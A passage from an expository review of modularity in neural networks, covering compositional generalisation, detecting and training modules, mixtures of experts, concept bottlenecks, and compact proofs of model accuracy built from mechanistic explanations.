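Measuring the effect of architecture requires training different designs on the same combinations, with the same number of examples and similar amounts of computation. Measuring the effect of coverage requires varying the number of distinct combinations while keeping the design and the number of examples fixed. Bahdanau and colleagues did both, and found that changing the chain to a tree cut the error rate in the hardest version from nearly 50% to almost 0. Going from one partner to two cut the average error of the network that learned its word assignments from 27.2% to 2.8%.

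For a fair comparison, both designs also need the same information. If a module network receives the correct layout, researchers could give the monolithic network the layout as an extra input, or make both networks learn it. Otherwise the comparison mixes the benefit of having modules with the benefit of knowing how to use them, and Mittal and colleagues found the second benefit to be much larger.

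A single score also can't show whether two designs differ only in how much data they need, so researchers can measure how many distinct training combinations each design needs to reach, say, 95% accuracy on new ones. If a monolithic network needs ten times as many as a modular one, modules save data, but if it never reaches that accuracy, they may provide an ability it lacks. Redhardt and colleagues' results fit the first case, since plain networks succeeded with enough coverage, and transformers, which have more built-in structure, made better use of the data.

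*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) compares image representations that encode objects separately with ones that do not. It reserves 20% of the combinations of object properties for testing and trains on smaller and smaller shares of the rest.

Controlling for computation can remove the advantage of modules. *I Have an Attention Bridge to Sell You* (2024) compared translation systems with equal computing budgets, including modular ones with separate parts for different languages. In most cases an ordinary transformer matched or beat the best modular system, although the experiments were small.

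*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) divides a robot's loss of performance on new instructions into three mathematical terms: one for changes in how often each part of an instruction occurs, one for new combinations of parts, and one for changes in how situations relate to actions. A policy with a separate module for each stage of the task removes the term for new combinations, but the other two still depend on the training data. For example, a robot with one module for picking up a cup and another for opening a drawer can follow an instruction to do both. But if it only practised opening the drawer with an empty hand, it may fail when it is holding the cup.

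## Modules inside a trained network and what they reveal

A developer who builds a robot controller with one module per skill knows what each module is for. Nobody assigns functions to the parts of a network trained end to end, so researchers have to test whether groups of units or weights have developed separate functions.

### Looking for clusters

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for groups of units with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups, which is close to Simon's near-decomposability. They measured this with the n-cut, which divides the strength of the connections leaving each group by the total connection strength of the group's units and adds up the results. Each internal connection counts twice in that total, once from each end. Suppose two groups each have internal connections of total strength 9, with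 strength 2 between the groups. Each contributes 2/(9 + 9 + 2) = 0.1, so the n-cut is 0.2. With strength 5 inside each group and 10 between them, it would be 1.

A few very large weights can produce clusters by accident, so Filan and colleagues also compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Six well-known image classifiers trained on ImageNet were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Smaller networks gave mixed results. A VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 was usually no more clusterable than its shuffled copies unless training included both dropout, which switches off random units, and pruning, which removes small weights.

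A network can be more clustered than a shuffled copy of itself and still have strong connections everywhere, so this comparison is a weak test of modularity. Clusters of weights may also have no distinct function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested this by disabling one cluster of units at a time and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from disabling each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Clusters were more important than the random groups unusually often, but not always more important on average. Units in a cluster also tended to respond to the same features of an image, though these features did not match the class labels. The clusters are therefore somewhat related to function, but a person still has to work out what each one does.

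### Isolating the weights for one task

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) chose a task and looked for the weights that a trained network needs to perform it. They froze the network's weights and learned a mask that keeps or removes each one. Gradient descent adjusted the mask so that the network still performed the task, while a penalty discouraged keeping weights that the task didn't need.

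They first trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, depending on a signal, and output the last two digits of the result. The masks for the two operations overlapped in the input and output layers but much less in the layers between, so the networks had partly separated the operations.

Another network had to compute a + b and c + d from separate inputs. It learned addition twice instead of learning one procedure and using it for both sums, as a programmer would. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that a simple feedforward network used for a + b, its accuracy on a + b fell from 100% to 20%, but its accuracy on c + d only fell to 94%. They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights have to both carry data to the right place and transform it.

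Duplicates like these undo much of the benefit of modules. Anyone trying to understand or verify the network must study addition twice, and training on one pair of numbers doesn't improve addition of the other. Csordás and colleagues also found weights that language networks needed only for particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed them all.

A mask identifies a set of weights that is enough for a task, but the full network may not rely on exactly that set.

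### Splitting a classifier by class

If a network really consists of modules, researchers should be able to take them out and use them separately. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), one laboratory's summary of its research, describes splitting trained classifiers into one module per class without losing accuracy. But two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree on many difficult inputs.

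In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Junyong Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test in April 2026. They make one component per class by masking units of the original network, and the class whose component gives the highest score wins. The split counts as a decomposition if it meets three conditions:

- On the fifth of inputs where the original network's margin is smallest, the combined components disagree with it at most 10% of the time.
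- No two components have an overlap above 50%, measured as the units they share divided by the units that either uses.
- Each component leaves out at least 30% of the units.

The second condition rules out components that are nearly the same network for every class. One pruning method disagreed with the original network on only 1% of the difficult inputs, but its components overlapped by as much as 99%.

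Lee and colleagues used their own method and found one case that passed. BERT-small, a language transformer, sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories with 5.2% disagreement, a maximum overlap of 36% and half the units removed from each component. The same architecture failed on news stories in four categories, with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer, failed on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers are easier to decompose than vision models, but one pass in two language tests is thin evidence for a general difference.

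Csordás and colleagues had found weights in CIFAR-10 classifiers that mattered to only one class. Removing the weights for "airplane" made the network label aeroplanes as birds or ships but hardly affected other classes. Both results can be true, because a class may depend on a few weights of its own and many shared ones. Lee and colleagues' tests fit this explanation. When they masked individual weights instead of whole units, the vision components could stay faithful to the original but overlapped almost completely.

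Lee and colleagues write that decomposition makes verification more scalable, but they report no verification times and leave the question to future work. Decomposition may not make verification faster, because a robustness proof has to compare the scores of different classes and so needs several components at once. Together, 14 components that each keep half of the original network's units contain about seven times as many units as the original. A proof about the components also doesn't apply to the original network on inputs where their outputs differ.

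### Training networks to form modules

Since ordinary training doesn't reliably produce clean modules, researchers have tried to encourage them. Filan and colleagues added a penalty that is small when a network is easy to divide into groups of neurons. In tests on tiny images of digits, the penalty made networks easier to divide with little loss of accuracy, but calculating it for large networks takes a lot of computation. They also tried starting training with stronger weights inside chosen groups, which adds almost no computation.

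Satvik Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*, used a simpler measure, the share of squared weights that lies inside the groups. With four equal groups and evenly spread weights, this share is 25%. They found that the groups in pretrained models were highly entangled. Rewarding a higher share during training led small image and language models to use smaller and more separate sets of units for different tasks. Neither study shows how much such training would reduce the performance of a large language model, where many tasks may need the same knowledge.

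**Gradient routing.** *Gradient Routing* (Alex Cloud and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which the developer decides which training examples may update which weights. In one experiment, a network compressed images of digits into a list of numbers. Images of the digits 0 to 4 updated only the half of the network that produced the first half of the list, and images of 5 to 9 updated only the other half. A new network given only the second half of the list could redraw the digits 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4.

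Igor Shilov and colleagues (2025) used a variant to confine knowledge of biology to chosen weights in a small language model trained on Wikipedia, then deleted those weights. When some training examples were wrongly labelled, this removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering the training data did. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common removal method applied after training. The model needed a few per cent more computation to reach the same general ability.

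With routing, the developer knows which weights were set aside for biology, but those weights can be as hard to interpret as any others. This kind of module therefore helps more with removing knowledge of biology than with understanding how the network uses it.

**Sparse weights.** For *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be 0. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each task, they then removed every unit the task didn't need, leaving what is called a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

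One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and a person can follow every step the model takes to do this. An early layer produces one signal that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model uses it to predict the matching mark.

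Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, because current chips are built for dense calculations and sparse networks are harder to train. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), methods that trace circuits directly in a model still do not scale to frontier language models.

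**Mixtures of experts** are the only modular design here that saves computation, and many of the largest language models use them. Some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral, which Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Each token therefore passes through about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters, although all 47 billion have to be in memory.

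Mistral's researchers found no obvious link between experts and topics, although the name "expert" suggests specialists in subjects such as law or medicine. Papers on biology and philosophy went to much the same experts. The choice of expert depended more on syntax. For example, the Python word "self" often went to the same expert. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found clearer specialisation by subject and vocabulary in OLMoE, a 2024 model with 64 smaller experts per layer, so how experts specialise depends partly on the model's design.

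There are several reasons why experts may not match human concepts:

- Developers usually penalise uneven use, because idle experts waste hardware. In a layer like Mixtral's, each expert should handle about a quarter of all tokens. If 2% of the training text is about law, an expert that handled only law would be far below its quota.
- The router chooses separately in every layer. Eight experts form 28 possible pairs per layer, so a topic could correspond to a pattern of pairs across many layers and not to any single expert.
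- Training rewards good predictions, and a division by grammar or by common word endings may serve that purpose better than a division by subject.
- All the experts in a layer read from and write to the same list of numbers, so one expert's output can change what every later expert does.

A related problem appeared when Mittal and colleagues trained modules without given assignments. The modules often failed to specialise by rule, even when the task consisted of separate rules.

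### Readable labels with hidden content

A designer can also make the values passed between modules readable. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained one part of a network to predict named concepts, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and another to predict the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. A doctor can inspect the concepts and correct one that looks wrong, and the second part then recalculates the severity.

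The concepts are usually probabilities, though, and a probability can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose a network reports bone spurs with a probability of 0.90 for mild cases and 0.92 for severe ones. A doctor would read both as "probably has bone spurs", while the second part of the network uses the difference to tell the cases apart, which is called concept leakage. If the doctor corrects either number to 1, that information is lost and the judgement may get worse, even though the correction was right.

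Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that this happens in practice. In one test, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was even or odd from only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The concepts should have been useless on digits that were neither, but the network did much better than chance. An image of a 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than an image of a 3 does, and the second part of the network can learn to use that difference.

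Rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 removes most of this information, but it lowers accuracy if the named concepts leave out something the task needs. Koh and colleagues also trained a version whose second part learned from the true concept labels, so it could not learn a hidden code. On a test with 200 bird species, this version had an error rate of 24.0%, compared with 19.9% when both parts were trained jointly and 17.5% for an ordinary network without concepts. Some of the gain from joint training may come from leakage, which would make the jointly trained model's concept labels less reliable.

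Explanations added after training can also mislead because the features they rely on may change when a sentence is reworded. In language models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to imitate part of the model using features that are easier to label. Ladner and Althoff tested how stable these features are in five models, including GPT-2 and versions of Gemma and Llama. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer, the overlap (shared features divided by all features in either list) ranged from 0.27 to 0.70, depending on the model and the type of imitation. At 0.27, only eight or nine of the 20 features stayed the same. In their example, a rewording changed the leading features from growing a pathogen to workplace culture, so a safety reviewer who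 relied on them would have approved a dangerous request.

The changes in features come partly from the models themselves. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of these small rewordings, so its features should sometimes change too. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a network verifier to prove a limit on how far the imitation can differ from the part it replaces. In GPT-2, this gap grew in later layers. Training the imitation with verification in mind cut the proven limit by about 90% in one layer, and the imitation then used fewer features at a time. Still, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would remain after a rewording.

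### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An explanation of how a network works can sound convincing and still be wrong or incomplete. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed testing explanations more strictly, by whether they help prove how accurate the network is. Running the network on every input proves its accuracy without requiring an understanding of how it works. A correct explanation should allow a much shorter proof.

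Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so if the input is 50, 49, 49, 49, the network gives just over half its attention to 50.

The first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network finds the maximum of both (5, 5, 20, 12) and (9, 9, 20, 12), it also finds the maximum of (5, 9, 20, 12). The proof therefore has to cover only combinations of three different numbers, and the computation it needs grows with 64³ instead of 64⁵. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

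Shorter proofs can't even go through all the combinations of three numbers, so they rely on more of the explanation, for example that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. The parts of the network that the explanation leaves out are small but not zero, so the proof assumes they do as much harm as possible and counts any input the network might then get wrong as an error.

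| Proof | Calculations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, worst cases taken separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with cruder error limits | 2²² | 0.0003% |
| Quadratic for attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

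Checking every input takes about four million times as much computation as the cubic proof, which gives a bound less than five percentage points below the true accuracy. The 28.3% bound is far below the true accuracy, but it still shows that the model does better than always answering 63, which would be right 6.1% of the time.

The figure falls from 70.2% to 34.9% because taking the worst case for each part of the network separately ignores the fact that both parts depend on the same number. The range-tracking verifier likewise treated the two x's in x − x as unrelated. Gross and colleagues recover much of the loss by moving most of what depends on the shared number into one of the two terms before taking the worst cases.

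Some errors have no pattern that a proof can use in this way. The table of attention scores, a product of several weight matrices, is very close to a simple pattern that depends only on the size of each number. Its main component is about 620 times as large as the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the small errors combine, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the proof became worthless. For example, if four factors are each off by up to 10%, the worst case is 1.1⁴, or 46% too high, although errors in random directions would mostly cancel. Proving that the errors cancel required multiplying out the matrices, the work that simplifying them was meant to avoid.

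### Larger networks and weaker guarantees

The transformers that find the largest number have only attention layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a layer of 512 ReLU units in a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. The network represents numbers as angles, and this layer has to double an angle. Yip and colleagues found that it does this by approximating an integral, the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one thin rectangle. The error of this approximation has a known limit, so they could bound the layer's behaviour in time proportional to its number of weights, without running all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

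This network can be understood even though its units don't each have a separate job. The units fall into groups, one for each frequency of the waves involved, but a single unit explains very little. The explanation is a formula for what hundreds of units do together, which a method that looks only for clusters would not find.

Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations of a network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing accounts of the same kind of network into proofs. Earlier accounts had left part of the behaviour unexplained, and the new account gave shorter proofs that guaranteed higher accuracy for the networks.

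In all these studies, people had to find the explanation and write the proof strategy for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes all of a model's layers with one shared set of features. If the description of one layer is off by at most ε, the next layer can multiply that error by up to its Lipschitz constant K and add a new error of up to t, so the bound becomes Kε + t. With K = 2 and t = 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the bounds were informative within a single layer but not for the whole model.

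Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same unit at once. Penalising this overlap during training made the description more modular. With the penalty, the description retained 63% of its performance when only the strongest feature at each unit in one layer was kept, compared with 10% without the penalty. Stronger penalties made the description less accurate overall.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has since moved away from both strict proofs and human explanations. *Competing with sampling*, ARC's post on its research in 2025, argues that the structure of a large network is probably too complicated for anyone to understand fully. ARC's explanations could be as long as the network and just as unreadable, because an algorithm would use them to estimate how the network behaves. Suppose a disaster requires three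 independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one disaster, but an algorithm that knew about the three events could estimate each probability separately and multiply them.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that such estimates can work in a simple case. Its algorithm uses a network's weights to calculate averages, correlations and similar statistics from layer to layer, without running any inputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than random testing, and its advantage grew for rarer events. The theory guarantees accuracy on average over networks with random weights, so it doesn't limit the error for any particular network. In 2025, ARC had made only partial progress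 on networks with a single hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer were trained.
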